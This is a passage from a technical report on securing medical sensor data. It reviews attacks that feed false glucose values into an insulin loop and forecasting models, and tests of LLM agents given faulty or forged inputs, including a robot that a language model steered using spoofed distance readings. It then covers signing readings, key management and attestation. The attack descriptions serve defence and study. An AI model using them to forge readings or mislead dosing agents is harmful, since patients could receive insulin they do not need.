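*ROAST* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, assumes an attacker who keeps altered vital signs within the range a body could produce and can match a false heart rate to the patient's blood pressure so that the two look consistent. Simple range checks offer little protection against this, and detecting it requires comparing the readings with the patient's history or an independent measurement.

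### False values in a working insulin loop

In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested how false values affect a dosing loop that includes a real sensor. Two computer-controlled pumps mixed glucose solution with a salt buffer and sent it through a flow cell, a small chamber holding the filament of a commercial CGM. A phone relayed the sensor's readings to OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller, which calculated a dose and passed it to a computer model of a person with type 1 diabetes. The model calculated the next glucose level, and the pumps adjusted the mixture to match. The cycle repeated every minute.

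This arrangement can reveal things a pure simulation cannot, such as whether the sensor's own software notices the attack. The researchers first checked that the rig behaved realistically. A glucose electrode they had prepared themselves, separate from the commercial CGM, responded to a new concentration after about 2.4 minutes. In a separate simulation of a 75 g carbohydrate meal, OpenAPS kept glucose in the target range 87.2% of the time, close to the 88.8% for the model's standard controller.

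In the main experiment, one simulated adult ate a meal containing 60 g of carbohydrate. In the attack runs, a custom phone app overwrote the sensor's readings with higher ones for a set period. Bird and colleagues measured the effect as the mean absolute relative difference, the average gap between the sensor's reading and the true glucose as a percentage of the true glucose. It averaged 3.6% across three runs without the attack and 18.8% across three attack runs. OpenAPS responded to the false readings by recommending more insulin than in the normal runs, with a spike about 100 minutes into the simulation.

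The CGM accepted the false values without reporting a fault. According to Bird and colleagues, sensors normally shut down when readings are anomalous or change too quickly, but this one kept running even when brief lapses in the attack made the reported glucose drop suddenly and then return. The genuine readings that came through during those lapses matched the glucose in the flow cell, so the sensor was still measuring correctly while the app replaced its results. A designer should not assume that a sensor's fault detection covers values changed after the measurement.

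The average error of 18.8% is also just under the 20% that Bird and colleagues cite as a criterion for clinical performance. A sensor can have a low average error and still be dangerously wrong for part of a run. For example, a sensor that is correct for three quarters of a run and reads 75% too high for the rest has an average error of 18.75%. During the inaccurate quarter, a true value of 90 would read as about 158.

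The experiment shows that this sensor and controller would pass false values through to a dose recommendation, but it provides much less evidence about how badly a patient would be hurt. Bird and colleagues tested one simulated adult, one meal and one controller, and they graph the extra insulin without giving an amount. They warn that an unnoticed attack could be life-threatening, but they do not report how long the simulated patient spent with low glucose. The loop contained no physical pump, so it did not test any limits that a commercial pump might impose. The simulated patient also could not notice symptoms such as shakiness and respond by eating or calling a nurse. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer, and the paper does not mention a fix.

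The best evidence of harm to real patients that Bird and colleagues cite is Abbott's recall of CGM sensors from one production line that gave falsely low readings. Some users had high glucose for days without knowing it, and reports linked to the problem included 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. No attacker was involved, and the errors ran in the opposite direction from those in the experiment, but the recall shows that users can rely on wrong sensor values long enough to come to serious harm.

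### Attacks on glucose prediction models

Some dosing software uses a forecast of glucose over the next 30 or 60 minutes. A machine-learning model makes the forecast from recent glucose readings, insulin doses, meals and other data. In principle, the inputs other than glucose readings could make the forecast less sensitive to a false reading.

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) attacked one such model in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*. They wanted to study DreaMed's Advisor Pro, but its algorithm is confidential, so they used a published neural network. The data covered six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. The attacker in their experiment could change only the CGM values but could read other data on the phone, such as meals and insulin doses. An automated tool with no access to the model's internal workings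 searched for false values that would make the model forecast high glucose.

The results varied greatly between patients. The ranges below give the share of cases in which the model wrongly forecast high glucose, from the least to the most vulnerable patient.

| True glucose | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

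These rates mostly reflect bad data rather than a weakness specific to machine learning. "High" meant above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and above 180 after a meal, and the tool had to choose false readings above those same thresholds. In most cases, the model received high glucose readings and forecast high glucose, which is reasonable given the data. The correction formula would make the same mistake every time. In one patient, however, the attack turned only 28% of the low readings after meals into high forecasts, so something in the other data or the patient's history was holding the forecast down. The researchers suggest that a richer history makes some patients' models harder to attack, but they did not test this.

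Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, repeated the attack on six more patients and again found large differences between patients. They placed three of the twelve patients in a less vulnerable group, and two of those three had an unusually high proportion of normal readings. They also scored how dangerous each wrong forecast would be, giving the worst score to forecasts of a high value when the actual value was low. The researchers chose the weights themselves because they had no access to specialists, and they acknowledge that they tested only one attack method on one type of system.

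One of their examples is a forecast that changes from 90 to 210 mg/dL. If the software put the 210 forecast into the correction formula for the patient in bed 12, it would recommend 2.5 units of insulin that the patient does not need. Neither study calculated doses or simulated the patient afterwards. Their success rates therefore count wrong forecasts, some of which would lead to little or no extra insulin.

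The studies may matter more for future pumps than for current ones. Mitra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the automated insulin delivery systems then on sale did not use machine learning, but expected some to adopt it soon. But conventional controllers are also vulnerable to false readings, as the OpenAPS experiment shows.

An attacker could mislead a forecasting model without altering any data. *GlucOS* describes someone serving a user food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, which changes the user's glucose and therefore the insulin command. The sensor's readings would still be authentic and accurate.

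### What language models do with false numbers

A language model could, in principle, flag a number that does not fit the rest of the record. If a patient has eaten nothing and was at 92 five minutes ago, a reading of 270 should raise doubts. There is little direct evidence on whether clinical agents flag forged sensor values, and the nearest experiments test other kinds of bad data.

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open models, one of them in two modes, as agents in a simulated electronic record and introduced faults into their tools. Some faults returned an outdated observation, another patient's data or a preliminary result that conflicted with the final one. Others made a service fail or left it unclear whether an order had gone through. With faults present, each model failed between 32.2% and 67.8% of the time on tasks it had solved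 without them.

That range does not measure how often the models accepted false data, because only 279 of the 806 faults in each set involved outdated, misattributed or conflicting observations. Most of the rest were technical failures. In a follow-up experiment that is more informative about the models' judgement, the researchers gave some agents an explicit checklist for verifying patient identity, evidence and completed orders. One model's success rate rose from 49.0% to 59.9%, but two others fell slightly, from 53.8% to 51.2% and from 70.0% to 69.4%. Instructions to be careful are evidently not a dependable defence, at least for models of this size. The largest had 20 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may do better.

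The correct observation was also still in the record, so an agent could find it by looking again. If an attacker forges a sensor reading before it reaches the record, looking again returns the same false number.

*Clinical Agents Don’t Care* tests whether agents that write to the medical record notice errors in patient identity, and *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* has models choose between genuine and altered medical guidelines. Neither experiment involves a forged measurement.

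The closest test of fabricated sensor data comes from robotics. In *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026), a language model steers a simulated wheeled robot. The robot's range sensor measures the distance to nearby objects in every direction. A program turns these distances into a short description, such as an obstacle close in front, and places it in the model's instructions. Sarkar's controller similarly turns a CGM signal into phrases such as "rising rapidly". In both systems, the model receives a description of the measurement but no evidence of where the measurement came from.

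Dorzhiev sent false distances over the robot's internal network, which did not check who sent them. When all directions appeared clear, the model drove forward. A fabricated obstacle in front made it turn left. Fabricated obstacles on every side made it stop, and it also stopped when the front was clear but the other seven directions were blocked. Each of the three attacks succeeded in 30 out of 30 runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Dorzhiev also tested four other models, but only with misleading text instructions.

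The settings made the model's answers nearly deterministic, so a perfect score over thirty runs of the same input is only slightly stronger evidence than one over a few. Dorzhiev considers the result unsurprising, because nothing in the controller compared the distances with other information. Stopping is also sensible when the surrounding obstacles are real.

A clinical agent might respond differently for several reasons. The experiment used one set of instructions and no live sensor feed. It also limited the model's answers to 50 tokens (roughly 40 words), which left little room for reasoning. The robot could only move or stop, whereas a clinical agent might be able to ask for a finger-prick test. The clinical agent might also have hours of earlier readings, a record of meals and a nurse's notes to compare with the new value.

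One of Dorzhiev's observations probably does apply to medicine. An attacker with this access could have sent commands straight to the robot's motors, but false distances are harder to notice because the logs show a reasonable response to an obstacle. Similarly, the record of a dose based on a forged 270 would show a high reading followed by an appropriate amount of insulin, and a reviewer would find no mistake in the agent's reasoning. Even a model that flagged a sudden jump to 270 might have no reason to flag a gradual rise to 150, which a late breakfast could easily cause.

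## Signing a reading at the device

If the CGM in the OpenAPS experiment had signed each reading before sending it, the controller could have detected the phone app's changes, because the app would not have had the sensor's private key. The app could still have blocked or delayed readings. The designer first has to decide which fields the signature will cover.

### A message for the 90 mg/dL reading

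For the patient in bed 12, eight fields totaling 24 bytes are enough. The layout below is invented. It shows the bytes in hexadecimal, where each pair of characters is one byte. The time is the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 14:05 UTC on 5 December 2026.

| Field | Content | Bytes | What someone could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format version | 1 | 01 | Make the receiver read the other bytes under a different layout |
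| Device | Sensor 7F3 | 00 00 00 00 00 00 07 F3 | Pass off another sensor's reading as this one's, if the two share a key |
| Measurement type | Glucose in tissue fluid | 00 01 | Present the reading as a blood glucose result |
| Value | 90 | 00 5A | Replace 90 with 270 |
| Unit | mg/dL | 01 | Relabel a reading of 20 mmol/L, which is 360 mg/dL, as 20 mg/dL |
| Quality status | Normal | 00 00 | Remove a warning that the sensor is still warming up |
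| Time of measurement | 14:05:00 | 6B 14 1A 0C | Present an hour-old reading as new |
| Counter | 1,042 | 00 00 04 12 | Resend a recent reading as a second measurement, or delete one without leaving a gap |

Signing the measurement type matters even more on a bedside monitor that uses one key for several quantities. If the signature didn't cover the type, someone could relabel a heart rate of 180 as a systolic blood pressure of 180, and the signature would still be valid. The signed message omits the patient's name, which hospital systems add later.

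The sensor and the receiver must also agree on how to turn a reading into bytes. In text, the same value could appear as 90 or 90.0, and a signature over one would fail for the other. Two different readings that produce the same bytes are more dangerous. If a design writes the value and a status code as text with nothing between them, a glucose of 20 with status 15 becomes 2015, and so does a glucose of 201 with status 5. An attacker could then present a severe low as a high without changing the signature. Fixed field lengths prevent this because every field starts at a known position.

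The format version should also determine the signature method. ML-DSA, a standard signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, can sign either the message or a hash of it, and can add a label called a context string. *Zirah* (2026), a design for a hardware signing device, notes that the verifier must use the same mode and context string as the signer.

### Signing, sending and checking

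Before signing, the firmware increases the counter and saves it to permanent memory. If it saved the counter after signing, a power failure between the two steps could give two readings the same number. Sie (2026), in *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum*, recommends using a hardware counter that can only go up and skipping ahead by a safety margin at every restart. The skipped numbers do no harm if the receiver requires only that the counter increase.

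The sensor then signs the 24 bytes and sends them with the signature. Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, produces 64-byte signatures, so the whole message is 88 bytes.

The receiver looks up the public key of sensor 7F3 and verifies the signature over the bytes exactly as they arrived, before converting any units. It then checks that the counter is higher than 1,041, the last one it accepted, and that the reading is no more than ten minutes old. Finally, it reads the quality status. The ten-minute limit is an example, and a clinician would have to choose one that suits the treatment. The table shows what happens to the original reading and to three copies.

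| What arrives | Signature | Counter | Age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, at 14:05:10 | Valid | 1,042 is above 1,041 | 10 seconds | Accepted |
| A copy with 90 changed to 270 | Invalid | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected as altered |
| An exact copy of the accepted reading, at 14:08 | Valid | 1,042 is not above 1,042 | 3 minutes | Rejected as a replay |
| A copy at 14:50, after someone blocked the original | Valid | 1,042 is above 1,041 | 45 minutes | Rejected as too old |

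The replay at 14:08 would have passed the age check, and the delayed copy passed the counter check, so the receiver needs both.

A receiver cannot tell an innocent delay from a malicious one. When a sensor sends its stored readings after a scan, the receiver can add them to the history but should not use them as the current value. If the newest reading arrives first, a rule that accepts only counter numbers higher than the last would reject all the others. The receiver can avoid this by remembering which numbers it has accepted, instead of only the highest. A gap in the numbers shows that readings are missing, but not whether an attacker removed them or the radio lost them.

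If the sensor's clock is unreliable, the receiver can send a challenge, a random number it has never used before, for the sensor to include in the signed message. If the receiver sends a challenge at 14:05:00 and gets a valid message containing it at 14:05:02, the sensor must have signed that message during those two seconds. The sensor could still have signed an old value, so its firmware has to take a new measurement after receiving the challenge. Challenges need a live connection in both directions, so they don't suit stored readings, but an agent could request one before raising a dose.

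Chip makers already sell parts that authenticate medical accessories by challenge and response. *Using Electronic Security to Protect your Revolutionary Medical Products* (Analog Devices, 2022) describes how this works. The host sends a message, and the accessory returns a message authentication code (MAC) computed with a shared secret. This lets the host reject a counterfeit probe before use, but it does not authenticate the measurements the probe sends afterwards unless each has its own MAC or signature.

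### Choosing between a MAC and a signature

A MAC takes less computation than a signature, but the sensor and the receiver must both keep its key secret. A receiver that checks signatures has no secret to keep, but Analog Devices notes that it must still protect the key it uses to check certificates, because an attacker who replaced that key could make the receiver trust a false sensor.

A camera prototype in *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) gives a rough idea of how computing times for MACs and signatures compare. Its 666 MHz processor took 2.5 milliseconds to compute a MAC over an image frame of about 614,000 bytes. Signing the 32-byte MAC took another 6.27 milliseconds, about two and a half times as long. The gap would be wider for a 24-byte reading, because a shorter message makes a MAC faster to compute but hardly changes the signing time. The prototype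 used a less common type of signature, so the ratio would differ for Ed25519.

For a CGM, the choice between a MAC and a signature depends mostly on who has to verify the readings. If the dosing software runs on the phone that receives them, a MAC between sensor and phone may be enough. It would not protect a hospital against malware on that phone, which could use the shared key to authenticate a false reading of 270. The hospital needs a signature from the sensor to check readings that have passed through equipment it does not trust. A sensor can also use both, with a MAC on every reading for the phone and a less frequent signature for everyone else.

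### How much data signatures add

Ed25519 signatures are small enough to attach to every CGM reading, but a future quantum computer could break them. The usual replacement, ML-DSA, has much larger signatures, at 2,420 bytes even in its smallest standard version, ML-DSA-44. The table gives daily totals for the 24-byte message and for one waveform channel with 500 two-byte samples a second.

| Source | Measurement data | Ed25519 signatures | ML-DSA-44 signatures |
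|---|---|---|---|
| CGM, 288 readings a day | 6.9 kB | 18.4 kB | 697 kB |
| CGM, 1,440 readings a day | 34.6 kB | 92.2 kB | 3.48 MB |
| Waveform, one signature a second | 86.4 MB | 5.5 MB | 209 MB |
| Waveform, one signature every ten seconds | 86.4 MB | 0.55 MB | 20.9 MB |

A hospital network or a phone can easily handle any of the CGM totals, but the sensor's radio is more limited. At Bluetooth Low Energy's basic rate of one megabit a second, a day's ML-DSA-44 signatures (3.48 MB) take at least 28 seconds to send, compared with 0.7 seconds for Ed25519. A Bluetooth packet holds up to 244 bytes of application data, so a reading with an Ed25519 signature fits in one packet, while one with an ML-DSA-44 signature needs 11.

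Signing every waveform sample is impractical because it would add 2.8 GB of signatures a day with Ed25519 and 104.5 GB with ML-DSA-44. A monitor should sign blocks of samples instead. With ML-DSA-44, each block needs to be several seconds long, or the signatures will take up more space than the waveform.

### Time and energy on small processors

*Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam, 2026) reports timings for both kinds of signature on a Raspberry Pi Pico, whose 125 MHz processor belongs to a family common in cheap sensors. The paper tests ECDSA P-256 instead of Ed25519. Both are elliptic-curve schemes with 64-byte signatures, but their speeds differ. The daily totals below are based on the paper's time per signature.

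| | ECDSA P-256 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to sign | 92.6 ms | 158.9 ms |
| Average time to verify | 321.4 ms | 44.0 ms |
| Estimated energy per signature | 7.3 mJ | 12.6 mJ |
| Estimated energy for 288 signatures a day | 2.1 J | 3.6 J |
| Estimated energy for 1,440 signatures a day | 10.6 J | 18.1 J |

Chhetri and colleagues estimated the energy figures by multiplying the times by a constant 79.2 milliwatts from the chip's datasheet; they did not measure power. If a sensor ran for 14 days on a coin cell holding 800 joules and signed a reading every five minutes, ECDSA would use about 4% of the battery and ML-DSA-44 about 6%. With a reading every minute, the shares would rise to about 18% and 32%, not counting the energy used by the radio. At the higher rate, a designer would probably need more efficient hardware or fewer signatures.

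Verification time can also matter on a small device. An insulin pump that checks the sensor's signature itself would take a third of a second per reading with ECDSA on this processor, but much less with ML-DSA-44.

ML-DSA's signing time is unpredictable because the algorithm discards candidate signatures that fail an internal test and tries again, needing a little over four attempts on average. In a separate run of 10,000 signatures, 1% took longer than about 584 milliseconds and the slowest took 1,157 milliseconds. A one-second delay makes no difference to a reading sent every five minutes, but it would be a problem for a monitor that has to sign a block every second.

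Memory limits may rule out some chips. The version that Chhetri and colleagues tested needed 50.6 kB of working memory to sign, more than many small processors have in total. Other software can use less memory by signing more slowly. Sie cites published results for a more capable processor, the Cortex-M4. One version of ML-DSA-44 signs on it in 23 milliseconds using 43.8 kB of stack memory, while another takes 72 milliseconds but needs only 5 kB.

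Purpose-built chips could reduce the energy further. MIT News' *New chip can protect wireless biomedical devices from quantum attacks* reports that post-quantum methods can raise power use by two or three orders of magnitude, and that protection against physical attacks multiplies energy use by at least a further factor of two or three. MIT researchers designed a chip the size of a needle tip for devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps, and found it 20 to 60 times more energy-efficient than the designs they compared it with. Härter's *Security ASIC for the Quantum-safe Pacemaker* puts the chip's consumption at 0.86 microjoules per operation but does not specify the operation, so the figure is a poor guide to the energy needed to sign a reading.

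### Signing several readings at once

A sensor can also save energy and data by using one signature for many readings. This requires a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short code, often 32 bytes. Changing any part of the data changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same code.

In a hash chain, the sensor hashes each message together with the previous hash:

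hₙ = H(mₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, mₙ is the nth message and ‖ joins two strings of bytes in order. If the sensor signs the hash after the twelfth reading, that signature covers all twelve and their order. The receiver recomputes the chain from the beginning, so it can't complete the check if even one message is lost.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets the receiver check one reading without having the others. For four readings, the sensor computes the hashes A, B, C and D. It then hashes A with B to get AB, C with D to get CD, and AB with CD to get the root, which it signs. To prove that the third reading belongs to the batch, the sender supplies the reading with D and AB. The receiver computes C, CD and the root, then checks the signature. Each proof in a tree of 100 readings needs at most seven 32-byte hashes, or 224 bytes.

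Sie adds several precautions. The device puts one prefix before a reading and a different one before a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off an intermediate hash as a reading. The signature also covers the device's key, the number of records, and a batch number that must increase. Each reading's hash includes a random value. Without it, someone who knew the other fields could discover a glucose reading by hashing each of the few hundred plausible values until one matched.

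With ML-DSA-44, signing once an hour instead of at every reading cuts the daily signature data for a five-minute CGM from 697 kB to 58 kB. Sie's records are longer, at 116 bytes each, and come from devices such as farm cameras. Signing each record separately means sending 2,536 bytes per record, while one signature per 100 records reduces this to 140 bytes.

Signing readings in batches delays the signatures. In an hourly batch of twelve readings, the first waits 55 minutes for its signature. In a batch of 100, it waits more than eight hours. The sensor should therefore send each reading immediately and the signature later, which also protects the data if the device fails before it signs. Until the signature arrives, an agent has to rely on a MAC or wait. With ten-second waveform blocks, the delay is usually acceptable, although an alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm should not wait for a signature.

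### How close to the transducer signing can start

An attacker who changes a reading before it is signed can get a valid signature on a false value. If the phone app in the OpenAPS experiment had signed the readings after replacing them, every signature would have been valid. *Signing Right Away* (2025), which is about cameras, calls this problem "garbage in, gospel out" and proposes protecting the connection between the sensor and the processor.

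If the CGM's own processor signs each reading, the hospital no longer has to trust the phone, but it still has to trust the sensor's firmware. If the analogue-to-digital converter is a separate chip, someone with physical access could also tamper with its connection to the processor. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) suggests putting a signing chip directly after the converter.

At that point, though, the CGM has no glucose value. The signature would cover a current of 20 nanoamperes, and software would still have to calculate 90 mg/dL from it using the background current and the sensitivity. An attacker who changed the stored sensitivity from 0.2 to 0.1 could turn the same signed current into a reading of 180 mg/dL. A designer who signs this early must also protect the calibration data and the calculation, for example with a second signature over the result and the software version that produced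 it.

A mass-market phone camera already works in two stages like this. Apple (2026) announced in September that the main camera sensor of the iPhone 18 Pro "can sign every pixel it sees". The feature is optional, and Apple did not offer capture in China or the European Union at launch. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes how it works. The sensor generates its own ECDSA key pair during manufacture and, according to Apple, never releases the private key. It signs the raw frame together with a digest of the timestamp and device information. A second chip signs a code derived from that signature, along with some camera settings. Apple's cloud service then checks the signatures, develops the raw data into an ordinary image and obtains a final signature for it.

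This arrangement gives the cloud software access to the raw image. In a simulation of such a service, Husain and Nguyen showed that an approved program could return exactly the expected image while secretly keeping enough information to reconstruct a small version of it. They do not claim that Apple does this. A CGM maker that moved the glucose calculation to the cloud would create a similar privacy risk.

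### A signature generated inside the sensor chip

*In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, *Nature Electronics*, 2026) describes a single chip that contains both the sensor and the signing circuits. The chip measured voltages from heart muscle cells growing in a dish and turned the readings into a stream of one million bits a second.

A circuit on the chip hashed the stream in blocks of 10.24 seconds. Each hash also covered a flag showing whether the chip had just restarted. The first block's hash included a time token, and each later hash included the previous block's hash. The token was the latest entry in a public blockchain, which nobody could have known in advance, so the recording must have ended after that entry appeared. The researchers then published the signatures on the blockchain, which showed that the recording existed by the time of publication.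 They recorded two blocks this way one day in August 2021 and could place them between 14:34 and 14:40.

The chip signed every hash with two separate 1,024-bit RSA keys. The first signature took less than half a second, but the data can leave the chip before the signature is ready. Together the two signatures add 256 bytes to 1.28 MB of data, or 0.02%. The die measured 3 by 3.8 millimetres, and the signing circuits took up a fairly large part of it because the team used an old manufacturing process. The main article gives no power figure, so it is unclear whether a battery-powered sensor could power the design.

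Cardes and colleagues acknowledge that they know the prototype's private keys, because the chip could not generate its own, and could therefore sign false data. They also acknowledge that the restart flag is a poor substitute for a counter that survives a power cut, and that the way they prepared the hashes for signing is unsuitable for real use. A medical version would need to fix all of these problems, but the experiment shows that a working biological sensor and its signing circuits can share a chip.

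### False signals still receive valid signatures

IOB's *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), from an institute that helped develop the chip, claims that nobody can tamper with the data before the chip secures it. That is fair for the digital data, but an attacker can still change what the sensor measures. Cardes and colleagues acknowledge that someone could feed false analogue signals into some designs, or hold a screen showing a manipulated picture in front of a signing camera. They expect high-resolution sensors to reveal traces of the screen. A CGM reports one number every few minutes, so its data offers far less detail for detecting this kind of manipulation.

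Signatures don't protect against ordinary drift, just as they don't protect against the infrared attack on the drip sensor. If sensor 7F3 has drifted and reports a true glucose of 100 as 90, it signs the same 24 bytes at 14:05 that it would sign if it were accurate and the true glucose were 90, so the receiver accepts them.

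## Managing device keys and linking each device to its patient

A signature from sensor 7F3 is useful only while the sensor's private key stays secret and the receiver knows which public key belongs to it. This is fairly easy to manage for a CGM that a patient wears for two weeks, because the certificate only has to last through storage and wear. It is harder for a bedside monitor, which may stay in service for 15 years, be repaired several times and change owners.

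### Creating and certifying a key

The safest place to create a key is in a secure element, a small chip inside the device that generates keys and signs with them but has no command for reading them out. Malware on the main processor can still send false readings to the chip for signing, but it cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. It is cheaper for the factory to generate the key and write it into the device's ordinary memory, but malware can read it there, and another copy may remain in the factory's files.

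The worst common mistake is to put the same key in every unit. Forescout's *MDHex Vulnerability* describes a private key for remote access that was identical across a line of GE Healthcare monitoring products. Anyone who extracted it from one unit could log in to the others and run code. Some of the affected devices accepted any software update, and others used the same key to authorise updates. The key could also have given an attacker access to the functions of GE's central station that hospitals use to admit patients and set the monitors' clocks. CISA's 2020 advisory, *GE CARESCAPE, ApexPro, and Clinical Information Center systems*, reported no known attacks. The GE key controlled logins, but if devices shared a key for signing readings, an attacker who extracted it could forge readings from any of them.

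Factories can also duplicate keys by accident. A May 2026 vulnerability record in CIRCL's *CWE 321* describes how NVIDIA gave many of its DGX computers identical keys by copying one base image onto them. A manufacturer can avoid this by having each unit generate its key after the software is installed, and by checking for duplicate public keys before shipping.

The manufacturer then issues a certificate that links the device's public key to its model and serial number. The key that signs these certificates needs more protection than any device key, since anyone who stole it could certify sensors that do not exist. Manufacturers therefore usually keep their main key offline and use a replaceable subordinate key for daily production.

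### Enrolling the device at the hospital

The manufacturer's certificate shows that 7F3 is a genuine sensor, but not that it belongs to this hospital. During enrolment, the hospital checks that certificate, compares the serial number with its purchase records and issues a certificate of its own. It can later withdraw its own certificate without involving the manufacturer. For disposable sensors, a hospital might keep a list of accepted serial numbers instead of issuing certificates.

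A weak enrolment service can give an attacker a valid certificate. Insinuator's *Manipulating Medical Devices* reports that an attacker could repeatedly guess the enrolment password for Philips patient monitors until the enrolment service issued a trusted certificate for connecting to them.

For these monitors, HIPAA Journal advises running the service only while enrolling devices and choosing a new password of 8 to 12 random digits each time. At an assumed 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker could try every 8-digit password in about 28 hours, which is too slow if the service runs for ten minutes but fast enough if staff leave it on all week. Trying every 12-digit password would take about 32 years.

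### Renewal and clock errors

Certificates expire partly so that a stolen key stops working even if nobody notices the theft. A shorter lifetime limits the damage but requires more renewals. MedCrypt's *The 47-Day Clock* (2025), from a company that sells security products to device makers, notes that TLS certificates from public issuers will last at most 47 days by 2029. A monitor that relied on such certificates for 15 years would need at least 117 of them. A hospital or manufacturer that issues its own certificates can choose a longer lifetime.

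Devices that spend time offline often miss their certificate renewals. MedCrypt's *Building Trust in a Connected World* mentions insulin pumps as devices that often lack a continuous connection. If a pump spends three months in a storeroom, its hospital certificate may expire, leaving it unable to authenticate itself to the renewal service. One remedy is to let the device use its longer-lasting manufacturer certificate to request a new hospital certificate. Staff also need to know in advance whether treatment may continue until the new certificate is issued.

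A device needs the correct time to check whether a certificate is valid. If a monitor's clock resets to 1 January 2000, the monitor will reject the gateway's certificate as not yet valid and refuse to connect. If the clock is set back a year, the monitor may accept a certificate that expired months ago. Clock faults do occur in medical devices. FDAnews' *FDA Provides Update on Smiths Medical's Recall* describes a recall of 118,055 syringe pumps over software faults that could, among other things, make the internal clock fail. To reduce the risk, a device can store the latest time it received from an authenticated source and reject any earlier time.

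### Repair, revocation and disposal

Replacing a monitor's main board often replaces the secure element too, so the repaired monitor has a new key and needs a new certificate. The old board may be installed in another monitor, which would then have the first monitor's identity. The hospital should revoke a monitor's certificate when it sends the monitor for repair or sells it. McKee bought his test monitor on eBay, and anyone who buys a used monitor could also get a working hospital certificate.

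An issuer can publish a list of revoked certificates or answer queries about individual ones, but a receiver that does not check will still accept a revoked certificate. According to CISA's *Philips Patient Monitoring Devices (Update C)*, several Philips monitors and their central station software checked revocation incorrectly or not at all. An attacker who obtained a certificate through the weak enrolment service could therefore have kept using it after the hospital revoked it. The flaws became public in 2020, and the fix for the monitors was not due until the third quarter of 2024.

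Revoking a key also casts doubt on readings already in the record. Suppose someone steals a monitor's key on 1 December and the hospital discovers the theft on 5 December. Readings from November are still valid, but the thief can sign a new message with a November date. The hospital can tell genuine readings from forged ones only if another system recorded when each reading arrived.

When a hospital disposes of a device, it should erase the keys, revoke the certificate and destroy any removable storage. Forescout found that some of the GE devices stored their data unencrypted on ordinary hard disks or memory cards, so anyone with a discarded unit could read the data.

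### Proving which software is running

These precautions all protect the key, but the firmware controls what the key signs. Even if a Contec monitor had a secure element, its unchecked update function could install a program that sent false heart rates for signing, and every signature would be valid.

Remote attestation addresses this gap by letting a device prove which software it has loaded. RFC 9334, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023, defines the roles. The device is the attester, a verifier assesses its evidence, and a relying party, such as the gateway, decides whether to trust the device. For a bedside monitor, the process could work as follows:

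1. When the monitor starts, a small program in permanent memory hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on.
2. Protected hardware combines each hash with the earlier ones, using r_new = H(r_old ‖ h), where h is the latest hash and r the stored result. Software that loads later cannot remove an earlier hash from r.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge.
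4. The protected hardware signs r and the challenge with an attestation key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares r with the values the manufacturer lists for approved software, then sends its verdict to the gateway.

RFC 9334 describes two ways to deliver the verdict. In the passport model, the device obtains a signed verdict and presents it to each relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the device's evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The passport model suits a device that moves between networks. However, the verdict must expire soon after the verifier issues it, because the device's software may change.

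The hospital also needs to know that the device which passed attestation is the one signing the readings. Otherwise, a compromised monitor could pass the challenge to a clean one and return its answer. DICE, a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group for small devices, prevents this by deriving a secret from the firmware itself:

K = F(device secret, H(firmware))

The device generates its signing key from K. Changing a single byte of the firmware changes K, so altered firmware gets a signing key that nobody has certified. Legitimate updates also change K, so the device needs a new certificate after each one.

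This kind of attestation covers only the software loaded at start-up. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program can alter readings without changing r, and a monitor that has run for six months can still answer a new challenge with hashes recorded when it started. Approved software may also contain known flaws, so the verifier has to stop accepting old versions. A supplier that releases harmful firmware will probably list its hash as approved.

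### Linking a device to its patient

Even a valid signature from attested firmware identifies the device, not the person wearing it. A separate record links the device to the patient. It should name both, give the link's start and end times, and state who made the link and how. Hospitals have four main ways to make or check this link.

| Method | What it observes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
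| Barcode scanning | A wristband and a device label, at one moment | Missing wristband; a scan of a spare label; a later move |
| Admission records | The patient's assigned bed and the device's assigned bed | A late update after either one moves |
| Location tags | The device's room or bed area | Neighbouring beds; a device that is nearby but not attached |
| Matching of physiological signals | Whether two sensors record the same heartbeat or movement | Weak signals; a reference sensor that is itself on the wrong person |

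The best-known barcode error rates are for wristbands and medicines, not monitors. *Continuous Wristband Monitoring Over 2 Years Decreases Identification Errors* (Howanitz, Renner and Walsh, 2002) followed 217 institutions, where the average share of wristbands with an error fell from 7.40% to 3.05% over the two years. Most of the errors were missing wristbands. A missing wristband is safer than a wrong one because it stops the scan, but staff may be tempted to find another barcode. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) found that nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes attached to carts and doorways, and overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medicines. Scanning a copy on a doorway would link a monitor to whichever patient had the room when the label was printed.

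Using admission records and location tags to link devices to patients adds no work for the nurse, but the link is only inferred from the device and patient being in the same place. These sources are more useful for detecting that a link may have become wrong than for creating one.

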